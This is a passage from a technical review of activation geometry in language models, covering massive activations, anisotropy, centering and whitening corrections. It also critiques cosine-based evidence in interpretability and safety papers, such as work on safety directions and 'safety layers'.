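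Suppose a prompt's first-token activation has length 1,000 and the other fifty activations each have length 20. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 50 × 400 = 20,000. Even with α = 0, one direction holds at least 98% of the total squared length, and the paper's bound limits the entropy to 0.25 bits, compared with a maximum of 5.67 bits for 51 tokens. If the other fifty activations are at right angles to one another, removing the first token raises the entropy to 5.64 bits.

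In six models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, entropy fell and more attention heads used the first token as a sink as the norm of that token's activation grew. From layer to layer, changes in the norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The sink disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits.

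This is good evidence that massive activations cause both effects in that model. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader theory that middle layers compress a prompt's content by discarding redundant information. In the worked example, entropy is low even though the fifty content tokens all point in different directions. The paper finds that αR is small compared with M, so most of the drop in entropy comes from the length of one row. Measuring compression of the content would require leaving that row out.

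Safety researchers often study the affected layers. In the proposed theory, the compressed phase runs from about 20% to 85% of a model's depth, and the paper's linear probes for text classification did best between 25% and 75%. In the last layers, the other tokens' activation vectors grow, and the first token's vector goes from over 1,000 times their length to less than ten times. A similarity curve across layers can therefore change shape just because the first token becomes more or less dominant.

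### Differences between models, and chat-template markers

Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests without a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models with and without this token. In Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models, massive activations appeared only when the token was present. In Gemma 3 they appeared either way, but were much smaller without it.

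| Model | Where massive activations occur |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Llama 2 13B | First token only |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | First token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 70B | First token, delimiters, and some words with little content, such as "of" |
| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | None without the beginning-of-sequence token |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Falcon-7B | Also some ordinary words, such as "polished" or "cold" |
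| OLMo 2 7B | None found with the beginning-of-sequence token |

Dropping the first token is therefore enough in some models but not all. Models also differ in how much they depend on massive activations. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.1 to 8,977 in Llama 2 7B, but only from 6.4 to 7.1 in Gemma 2 9B and from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4.

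Instruction tuning does not remove massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them at largely the same positions and with similar values in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral as in the base models. In Mixtral, however, those on line breaks disappeared after tuning. These tests did not measure chat template markers, so conclusions about those markers rest partly on inference.

The first template marker probably has a massive activation in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, because massive activations in both families form on the first token. Llama 3.1's template starts with the beginning-of-sequence token, and Qwen3's starts with the marker that opens a turn. Markers later in the prompt resemble delimiters, but the Mixtral result shows that a delimiter can lose its massive activation during tuning, so the published results for ordinary delimiters don't establish whether these later markers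 have one. A researcher can check by recording the length of every token's activation at the layer under study. Deleting all template markers as a precaution would also discard the information that some of them carry about whether a request is harmful.

### What happens when researchers average over tokens

Take two unrelated prompts like the one above, each with a first token of length 1,000 and fifty content tokens of length 20. The first token's activation, s, is the same in both prompts. Let a and b be the sums of the content activations in the two prompts. If a, b and s are at right angles and a and b are equally long, s takes the place of the common mean in the earlier formula, and the cosine between the two averages is

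|s|² / (|s|² + |a|²).

Dividing both sums by 51 doesn't change the angle between them. If the content activations within each prompt are also at right angles to one another, |a|² is 50 × 20² = 20,000. The cosine is then 1,000,000 / 1,020,000, or 0.980, so two prompts with unrelated content look nearly identical. Leaving out the first token would make the cosine 0.

The result depends on how much the content tokens reinforce one another. If their average cosine within each prompt is 0.2, |a|² rises to 216,000 and the first token dominates less:

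| Length of the first token | Cosine of the averages, content tokens at right angles | Cosine of the averages, content tokens with average cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.980 | 0.822 |
| 2,000 | 0.995 | 0.949 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| First token dropped | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a mild case. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the first token's activation vector in Llama 3 8B is between 100 and 1,000 times as long as those of the other tokens, which corresponds to the second and third rows.

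Mean squared error avoids the problem only if the first token is exactly constant. Suppose its largest coordinate varied with a standard deviation of 141, as in Llama 2 7B. The expected squared difference between two prompts in that coordinate would be 2 × 141², or about 39,800, before averaging. All the content in the first example contributes 2 × 20,000 = 40,000, so about half of the measured distance would come from small fluctuations in that coordinate.

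Leaving a token out of the average changes only the recorded data, so it is safe even when the model depends on that token. Changing the token's activation while the model runs, however, can reduce its accuracy. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest coordinates of the first token in a tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 87% to 29%. Running a model without its beginning-of-sequence token also changes the computation, though published pipelines do not always document this. Owen and colleagues found that omitting the token worsened predictions in every Gemma model they tested.

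### Competing explanations of anisotropy

Massive activations can explain why averages over tokens look alike, but not why ordinary tokens have similar activations. Rare tokens may explain that similarity. During training, each prediction raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others. A rare token is almost never correct, so training keeps pushing its vector in a similar direction. According to Godey and colleagues, Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that this causes rare and unused tokens to push all representations away from the origin.

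Biś and colleagues built on this in 2021, attributing anisotropy to a drift of all representations in one direction. They found that subtracting the mean made the representations almost perfectly isotropic. This shows that the representations share an offset, but doesn't identify its cause.

Godey and colleagues tested the rare-token explanation on models that read characters or bytes instead of subwords. All of these models had substantial average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes tended to have more. In every speech model they tested, average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Rare words therefore can't be the whole explanation, although characters and bytes also differ in frequency.

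"Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers" proposes that self-attention itself favors anisotropy. In an untrained BERT block, the outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. Adding a larger common offset to the inputs made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. In checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and key moved along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, as attention grew more concentrated. Training may therefore produce a common offset because the offset helps heads focus. But the title's claim is too strong, because one attention-based vision model, MiT, had almost no anisotropy, and another, ViT, had little in any layer.

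None of these accounts explains why the extreme values sit in individual coordinates, since a shared direction could just as well be spread over thousands of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues that attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which gives individual coordinates a special status. The paper also cites *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), which trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a different algorithm and avoided the usual outliers.

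These explanations are largely compatible. Rare tokens and attention could create a common offset, while Adam determines whether large values line up with single coordinates.

### Experiments on the causes of massive activations

McClendon and colleagues tested how training with AdamW regulates the size of activations. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights. In a model with 51 million parameters, they resumed training near the point where activations were largest. The median activation at the sink token fell by 11% with weight decay, even at a constant learning rate, but kept growing without it. In separate runs, stronger decay lowered the peak of the massive activation, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the decay setting.

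They also found evidence that Adam plays a role. In Pythia-410M, the raw training signal that maintains the large coordinates was about 100 times too weak to offset weight decay, but it was strong enough after AdamW rescaled it. This explains how the coordinates stay large, but not why those particular coordinates become large. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed shared none of their three largest coordinates. A list of coordinates to exclude therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another, even if the two have the same architecture and training data.

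Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the idea that they arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final output. Vemula split the residual stream into two and took the model's predictions only from a protected stream. That stream should have had no outliers if the idea were correct, but in models with 160 and 290 million parameters it developed a large coordinate concentrated on the first token.

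Vemula concludes that the outliers probably have a function, but the experiment gives limited support for this. In the larger model, the largest coordinate of the protected stream was only seven times the median, far below Sun and colleagues' threshold. The ordinary comparison model lacked the usual pattern, since its largest coordinate was no bigger at the first token than elsewhere. A third model, which normalized its queries and keys before comparing them, had almost no concentration on the first token and predicted text about as well as the others.

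Owen and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model without massive activations by replacing the normalization layers with a simpler function. Its largest activation was 47, compared with 1,416 in the standard version, and its average accuracy on downstream tasks was only slightly lower (49.9% versus 50.3%). Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less than in the standard version.

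The link between massive activations and attention sinks depends on the model. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, removed the sink in Llama 3 8B by clamping three massive coordinates, which agrees with the result of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. But Li reports that GPT-2 and Pythia, which use a different kind of normalization, produce their sinks by other means. Vemula cites work in which a modified attention formula removed the sink but left the massive activations in place. Determining whether a token will dominate an average therefore requires measuring the length of its activation, not just finding an attention sink.

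## Centering, standardization and whitening, and when they help

The common mean, rogue dimensions and massive activations distort comparisons in different ways, so no single correction handles all of them. Researchers mainly use five corrections:

| Correction | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Centering | Compute the common mean m over a stated set of inputs, and replace each activation h with x = h − m |
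| Standardization | Center, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation |
| Removing top components | Center, find the k perpendicular directions u₁, …, uₖ with the most variance, and replace x with x − Σ(uⱼ·x)uⱼ |
| Whitening | Center, then replace x with (C + εI)^(−1/2) x, where C is the covariance matrix and I the identity matrix |
| Baseline subtraction | Replace a raw cosine s with s − μ, where μ is the average cosine of random pairs |

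Whitening divides an activation's component along each principal direction by √(λ + ε), where λ is the variance in that direction. The small constant ε, called the ridge, prevents whitening from multiplying components with almost no variance by very large numbers. With ε = 0.001, the multiplier can't exceed about 32.

Each correction can change some measurements and must leave others exactly as they were:

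| Measurement | Centering | Standardization | Removing top components | Whitening | Baseline subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two raw activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the same amount for every pair |
| Nearest neighbors by cosine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Squared distance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Difference of means | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cosine of two differences of means | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
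| AUROC along a fixed direction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AUROC of a retrained linear probe | No | Only through regularization | Yes | Only through regularization | – |

Centering does not change the AUROC along a fixed direction w when the score is the dot product w·h, because subtracting the mean activation m shifts every score by the same amount, w·m. If the score is the cosine between w and the activation, centering also changes the activation's length in the denominator and can reorder the cases.

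The experimenter must also subtract the same mean from every activation, because subtracting each class's own mean would reduce the difference between the class means to zero. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth directions without labels, deliberately centers two groups of statements separately.

### What centering repairs

Centering matters most when a researcher starts with the average of a single set of activations. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to steer a model toward a style for which they had examples but no natural opposite, such as fantasy stories. They described each activation in the example texts as

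hᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ,

where f is the direction for the style, b an offset common to all text, and vᵢ whatever is particular to one token. Averaging cancels most of the vᵢ and leaves αf + b. Subtracting the average over a sample of general training text removes b.

In GPT-2 XL, the uncentered averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories were all closest to the same five vocabulary items, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centering, the fantasy vector was closest to words such as "enchanted" and "mystical". A second experiment used average activations from examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, to make GPT-J-6B perform those tasks. Centering raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%. It did not help in every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it would. Steering vectors made from two contrasting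 sets gain nothing from centering, because the subtraction already cancels b.

Centering can also remove false agreement between two sets of learned directions. *Ablating Archetypes* examines sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into reusable directions. Earlier researchers had reported that an "archetypal" version learns nearly the same directions on every run, as measured by cosine. That version builds its directions from cluster centers of the activations, so without centering they all contain the common mean and look alike. In a vision model, centering cut the average cosine between cluster centers from 0.298 to −0.001, similar to the drop described earlier for Pythia.

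The paper's main objection, which is separate from this one, is that the archetypal runs had all started from identical directions. With random starting points and centered activations, two archetypal runs ended about twice as far apart as two ordinary ones (0.35 versus 0.17).

*Ablating Archetypes* recommends centering but not standardization, arguing that the coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for rogue dimensions, which do lie on individual coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardization can correct for these when centering does not.

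Robbani gives an example of centering that seems to help but doesn't. The study asks whether Mistral-7B places demographic groups close together when their members give similar answers in opinion surveys. The 169 groups belong to six types, such as age combined with party or race combined with religion. Robbani correlated cosine distances between groups at layer 17 with distances between their survey answers, before and after subtracting the mean of all the groups:

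| Comparison | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| All groups pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party only | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income only | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion only | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centering raised the pooled correlation by more than half but lowered the correlation within each of the three types that Robbani tested. Robbani attributes the pooled gain to a better match of scale between types and doesn't use centering elsewhere in the study. The correction may work poorly within a type because each type has its own attribute labels, so its groups share wording that the other types lack. Subtracting the mean over all types removes only what all of the prompts have in common. A comparison within one type would need that type's own mean.

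### Angles that centering creates

Suppose an experimenter has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with mean activations m₁ and m₂. The common mean is m = (m₁ + m₂)/2. After centering, the group means are

m₁ − m = (m₁ − m₂)/2 and m₂ − m = −(m₁ − m₂)/2.

The centered means point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, whatever the prompts contain. Unequal group sizes change only the lengths of the means. A random split of the same prompts would also give −1, so this cosine is not evidence that the model represents harmful and harmless requests as opposites.

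A weaker version of this artifact affects individual activations. Let δ = (m₁ − m₂)/2. Each centered activation is then δ or −δ plus its deviation from its group's mean. If these deviations are unrelated, the dot product of two activations averages |δ|² within a group and −|δ|² across groups. Positive cosines within groups and negative cosines across them therefore show only that the means differ, which a difference in format or length would also cause.

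With more groups the forced angle is less extreme. If k vectors of equal length a sum to zero, then

0 = |Σxᵢ|² = ka² + k(k − 1)a²c̄,

where c̄ is their average pairwise cosine. It follows that c̄ = −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three groups and −0.11 for ten. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, ran into the case of three groups when studying posts by AI agents on a social platform. Kopteva sorted the posts by age, averaged the text embeddings in each of three age bands and subtracted the overall mean. The average angle between the results was 120.0°, compared with about 90° for random directions. An angle of 120° has a cosine of −0.5, and Kopteva correctly treats it as a product of the centering. The same constraint pushes the average cosine of a large set of cluster centers toward zero, so the near-zero averages in *Ablating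 Archetypes* do not show that the centers are evenly spread.

Computing the mean from separate reference text avoids forcing the compared activations into opposite directions. But a mean over encyclopedia articles doesn't include the contribution of a chat model's template, so prompts in that template would still share a large offset after centering. Computing the mean from prompts that use the same template but aren't part of the comparison solves both problems.

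### Why centering was not enough for 21 multilingual models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages. They used 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters and 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. To check the measures independently, they trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it in other languages, since a model that shares representations across languages should transfer more of what it learns.

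In the layers where the models seemed to share most, random pairs of activations had an average cosine of 0.86 to 0.99. The four measures gave very different results:

| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with transfer | p-value within model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Whether the same pairs of sentences are similar in both languages | 0.14 | 0.93 |
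| Mixture-model dominance | How often a token fits another language's cluster better than its own, within the directions that hold 98% of the variance | 0.52 | 0.056 |
| Average neuron correlation | Each coordinate's values on translated sentences | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Interlingual local overlap | How many languages appear among a token's five nearest neighbors | 0.90 | 0.014 |

Holmström and colleagues argue that the shared direction of the activations inflates CKA. Their own formula rules this out, at least for the common mean. Let X and Y hold the activations for n sentences in two languages, with one row per sentence. Linear CKA is

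CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Before applying it, Holmström and colleagues subtract each column's mean, which removes any constant offset.

Centering leaves the differences in variance, however, and CKA magnifies them. The formula can be rewritten in terms of the variances λᵢ and λ′ⱼ along the principal directions of X and Y:

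CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σλᵢ² Σλ′ⱼ²),

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation, across sentences, between direction i in one language and direction j in the other. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance in each language and 100 others hold 0.1% each. If the dominant directions match perfectly, CKA is at least 0.81/0.8101, or 0.9999, even if the other 100 have nothing in common.

Many of the models are more extreme than this example. In all the Qwen3 models, in SmolLM3 and in BLOOM from 1.1 billion parameters up, at most two components held 98% of the variance at the layer where mixture-model dominance peaked. Holmström and colleagues computed these components from centered activations, so centering had not removed the imbalance. When they trained probes to identify a token's language, accuracy in the affected layers dropped to chance inside the dominant components but stayed at 96–99% in the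 remaining directions. A researcher who kept only the high-variance directions would therefore conclude that the activations no longer encoded language.

The cosine similarity between random pairs of activations doesn't show whether centering will help. It is 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but explaining 98% of the variance takes 3,477 components in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. Centering would fix most of the distortion in OPT-6.7B but little of it in Qwen3-8B.

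The component counts come from individual tokens, while CKA used sentence averages, so the counts don't fully explain why CKA failed. Massive activations could connect the two. If a sentence's average includes a first token with the constant activation s, that token contributes s/T, where T is the number of tokens. If s has norm 1,000, its contribution has norm 50 in a 20-token sentence and 25 in a 40-token one. Centering removes the average contribution but not this variation. Since long sentences usually have long translations, CKA would then be high in any model because it would partly measure sentence length. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the narrow range of CKA scores, which ran from 0.58 to 0.73 even though OPT was trained mostly on English.

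The two more successful measures limit the influence of large directions. Average neuron correlation gives each coordinate equal weight, much as standardization does. Interlingual local overlap uses only the identity of the nearest neighbors. Centering changed its peak score by 0.003 on average and at most 0.010. When Holmström and colleagues computed it from sentence averages instead of tokens, centering changed it by up to 0.127, so averaging made it more sensitive to the common mean.

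This is moderate evidence for neighborhood measures. The 21 models come from only five families, and without the OPT models, the correlation for local overlap falls from 0.90 to 0.78. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that transfer may depend on languages mixing locally, which would favor a measure of local mixing. The evidence against relying on CKA alone is stronger, since CKA did not predict transfer on any of the five tasks.

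### Whitening and the number of samples

Whitening directly corrects uneven variance, and it can work well with enough data. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitened vectors of 100 to 768 coordinates from seven models, estimating the covariance from up to 100,000 samples. In GPT-2, the average cosine of random pairs fell from 0.997 to 0.001. The correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.263 to 0.620 on one standard test and from 0.097 to 0.411 on another.

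The benefit was smaller or absent in models with milder anisotropy. For the two of the seven models trained specifically to produce useful sentence similarities, whitening made no significant difference on words and lowered the correlation on sentences, in one case from 0.840 to 0.786.

With few samples, whitening destroys the information in the data. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, give the basic argument. Write the n centered activations as the columns of a matrix with singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ. Whitening replaces the singular values in S with ones, up to a constant factor, which leaves UVᵀ. The dot products between the whitened samples are the entries of

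(UVᵀ)ᵀ(UVᵀ) = VVᵀ.

If the number of samples, n, is no greater than the number of dimensions, the centered samples generally span n − 1 directions, and VVᵀ is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. The whitened samples then all have the same length, and the cosine between any two is −1/(n − 1). Every pair is also the same distance apart, whether the two prompts are nearly identical or unrelated.

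Wadia and colleagues prove that whitening affects learning as well as distances. A network with a fully connected first layer and suitably random starting weights can learn from its inputs only through their dot products. If the training and test data are whitened together and have at least as many dimensions as samples, the network's predictions carry no information about the test labels. Whitening with statistics from the training data alone leaves some ability to generalize, and the damage is minimal when samples greatly outnumber dimensions.

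A recent safety paper whitened with too few samples. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied why training on harmless reasoning problems makes two Qwen2.5 models comply with more harmful requests. They computed a safety direction, which is the average activation after a refusal minus the average after compliance, and a reasoning direction, which contrasts correct with incorrect solutions. They then measured the whitened cosine of the two directions a and b:

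cos_w(a, b) = aᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹b / √(aᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹a · bᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹b)

In the 3-billion-parameter model it was negative from layer 10 and reached −0.23. In the 7-billion-parameter model it was negative from layer 4 and reached −0.75. Zhu and colleagues conclude that better reasoning moves activations away from safe behavior.

Zhu and colleagues estimated C from 600 prompts, half of them harmful, and set ε to 0.001. The models have 2,048 and 3,584 coordinates. A covariance matrix from 600 samples has rank 599 at most, so at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one show no variance. In these directions, which make up most of the space, the ridge alone determines how much weight each direction gets. The equal-distance result does not apply directly, because Zhu and colleagues whitened two directions computed from other texts, not the 600 prompts.

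That weight is very large because the formula divides by λ + ε, which is 0.001 wherever the sample shows no variance. Suppose a tenth of each direction's squared length is in the unmeasured part, and the rest lies along directions with a variance of 1. The unmeasured part contributes 0.1/0.001 = 100 to the whitened squared length, and the rest contributes about 0.9. The whitened cosine would then depend almost entirely on directions about which the 600 prompts provide no information. A sizable unmeasured part is plausible because the safety and reasoning directions come from the ends of full responses, while the covariance comes from the ends of prompts.

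Zhu and colleagues report that the condition number of C + εI, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, stays below 400,000. A computer can therefore invert the matrix accurately, but 600 prompts may still be too few to estimate it. Ono and colleagues used the same ridge, but with up to 100,000 samples for at most 768 coordinates. Recomputing the cosine with several thousand more prompts, or with a range of ridge values, would show whether its sign is reliable.

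The reasoning direction has another problem that whitening can't fix. The correct solutions were reference texts, such as official competition answers, while the incorrect ones were the model's own output, so the direction may partly separate reference prose from the model's style.

Zhu and colleagues' proposed remedy, a training penalty on movement along the safety direction, doesn't depend on the whitened cosine. Applying the penalty to five layers of the larger model reduced harmful responses from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.3% before reasoning training. A similar penalty on seven layers of the smaller model had little effect, and the researchers had to extend it to more layers. These results support using the safety direction, but the explanation that reasoning and safety are geometrically opposed remains poorly supported.

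### A fair null for the cosine of two directions

A cosine of −0.2 between two directions is meaningful only if unrelated directions would rarely give a value that far from zero. The usual null assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere, which gives the cosine a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. Differences between group means violate this assumption. If similar prompts are split into two groups at random, the difference between the group means is pure noise, but that noise is largest along the directions in which activations vary most.

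Let a and b be two independent noise directions with this property, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal directions. The dot product a·b averages zero, and its square averages Σλ². The squared length of each vector averages Σλ. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore approximately

√(Σλ²) / Σλ = 1/√D, where D = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

D is the effective dimension, or participation ratio, and equals k in the definition of IsoScore. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) derives this null for a problem in quantum computing, but the argument applies to any vectors with uneven variance. In a model with 4,096 coordinates but an effective dimension of 20, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.22, compared with 0.016 under the usual null. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore less than one standard deviation from zero, whereas the usual null would put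 it at about 13.

The difference is just as large in real data. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B by asking the model about each word and subtracting the average activation for 100 unrelated words. The vectors have 5,376 coordinates, so their pairwise cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.014 under the usual null. The actual cosines had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 13. Some of the concepts are related, which widens the spread, but a cosine of 0.3 between two of these vectors would be unremarkable.

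If the effective dimension were 20, the threshold for steering vectors in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* would rise from at most 0.036 to 0.45.

Estimating D requires care:

- The activations must be centered. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the variety of text from language models, notes that the mean direction otherwise dominates the result. With a common mean of length 10 and deviations of length 3 spread over many directions, the uncentered value would be about 109²/100², or 1.2.
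- Small samples lower the estimate. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that 256 samples from a distribution with an effective dimension of 64 give about 51. The relation is roughly 1/estimate = 1/D + 1/n. Since a low estimate makes the null wider, this error makes a test more cautious.

The formula also holds only if the two directions come from separate data. Suppose a researcher computes one direction for deception and another for harmful requests, subtracting the average for the same harmless prompts from each. If all three averages are only noise, in equal amounts, the two directions have an expected cosine of about 0.5 because they share the noise in the harmless average.

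Shuffled data can account for such details, but the shuffled direction may not be independent of the real one. *SteerCheck* warns of this for its sign-flipping baseline. If each pair's difference is a shared effect δ plus individual noise e, averaging n pairs with random signs shrinks both parts by a factor of √n. When δ and e are equally long, the resulting direction typically has a cosine of around ±0.7 with δ, regardless of the number of pairs. This baseline is therefore hard to beat, and failing to beat it doesn't show that a direction is meaningless.

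Another option is to compare the cosine between two concept vectors with the cosines between one of them and many other concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts from contrasting sets of stories, and its vector for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the others. Its cosine with any particular concept would have to be well above 0.163 to indicate a special relationship.

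Noise can also hide a relationship by lowering the cosine between two directions that truly agree. To measure this effect, researchers can split the data in half and compare the vectors from each half. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, most vectors from random halves had a cosine of at least 0.91, but for the emotion and spatial image vectors in two models it was only 0.45 to 0.84. *From Stories to Features* uses such split-half scores to judge whether two similar concepts have distinguishable directions.

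Effective dimension also determines how much chance inflates CKA. For two unrelated sets of roughly normal activations with the same effective dimension D, the expected score from n samples is about D/(n + D). With 300 prompts, that is 0.06 if D is 20 and 0.77 if D is 1,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) showed that, on random matrices, standard CKA rose as features came to outnumber samples, while a debiased version stayed near zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses the debiased version and confirms its main trends with a nearest-neighbor measure.

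Zhu and colleagues used the standard version of CKA with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the layers where reasoning training had changed activations more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They measured change as 1 − CKA and divided the harmful-prompt value by the harmless-prompt value. In the smaller model this ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23, where CKA between the original and retrained models was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones. The inflation would affect both scores equally only if the two sets of prompts had the same effective dimension. They probably don't, because the harmful set contains ten categories of harmful requests and the harmless set contains a broad mix of instructions.

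### The case against routine correction

Anisotropy can distort a measurement without harming the model. In Holmström and colleagues' study, the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models transferred best between languages and were also among the most anisotropic. Holmström and colleagues cite Rudman and Eickhoff's finding that making activations less isotropic during fine-tuning can improve performance, and other researchers' point that perfect isotropy is incompatible with clusters. A concept that divides activations into two clear groups necessarily adds variance along the line between the groups.

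The top principal component may therefore be the difference under study, and removing it would then delete the effect, as deleting a rogue dimension can. Whitening keeps the component but shrinks it to the same scale as every other direction, including those that are mostly noise. Wadia and colleagues show the drawback in a linear model. Ordinary training learns high-variance directions first, so stopping early favors them over noise, whereas training on whitened data learns signal and noise at the same rate.

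A more general objection is that no version of the geometry is the true one. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, stretched the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. This left the predictions identical, but in one network it changed the cosines between inputs by 0.13 on average and replaced one or two of each input's ten nearest neighbors. Cain regards whitening as one choice of geometry, which a researcher should make explicitly.

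This argument applies only partly to language models. Normalization in a transformer depends on the length of the residual stream vector, so later weights can't generally compensate for an arbitrary stretch. They can compensate for a rotation, but rotations don't change cosines. The raw geometry of the residual stream is therefore less arbitrary than that of the layers Cain tested. Even so, a raw cosine can still depend mostly on coordinates that hardly affect the output.

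The choice of correction can also change the result. Ono and colleagues applied ten tests of social bias to each of their seven models, and whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of the 70 cases: 12 associations lost significance and 10 gained it. Some changes were clearly improvements. Before whitening, GPT-2 associated weapons with pleasant words more than musical instruments, and afterwards the association had the expected direction. For most of the other changes, there is no independent way to tell which version is right. The number of changes also did not follow the severity of the anisotropy. RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had one change, and word2vec, with 0.059, had three. A researcher who tries several corrections and reports only one can get a significant result by chance, which is a good reason to choose the correction in advance and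 publish the raw scores as well.

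## The "safety layers" claim and cosine curves for harmful and harmless prompts

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses cosines between uncentered activations to argue that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a chat model are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. It calls these "safety layers" and proposes keeping them fixed during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data look harmless.

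The evidence for safety layers comes from cosine curves, an experiment that scales the weights of certain layers, and another that freezes them. A mean shared by the activations can distort only the curves, because the two experiments measure the model's behavior. However, the scaling experiment starts from a range of layers chosen using the curves.

### How the curves work

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeat the cosine method in four chat models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B:

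1. Run 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions through the model, and record the last token's activation at every layer.
2. Draw random pairs of ordinary questions (normal–normal pairs), and random pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question (normal–malicious pairs).
3. Average the cosine for each kind of pair at every layer, and plot the two averages as curves.
4. Convert the cosines to angles, and average the difference between the two kinds of pair.

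The curves nearly coincide in the first few layers. They separate in the middle layers, and the gap then levels off. The layers where the gap widens fastest are a first estimate of the safety layers.

This pattern is easy to reproduce. Li and colleagues replaced the harmful questions with nine other samples, and the curves separated in about the same layers each time. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same shape in Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 500 random pairs of each kind. They conclude that safety layers exist and that the earliest layers process malicious and normal requests identically.

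The conclusion about the earliest layers doesn't follow from last-token activations. Both studies use these activations, but neither method description mentions a chat template. With a template, every prompt ends in the same marker. In these models, the marker enters the first layer as the same vector whatever the question, so every pair of prompts starts with a cosine of exactly 1 and the two curves have to start together. The question's own tokens may already differ between harmful and ordinary requests before attention has carried that difference to the end of the prompt. Without a template, the last token is usually a question mark or a full stop, so the early part of the curves would partly reflect punctuation.

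### How the common mean changes the gap

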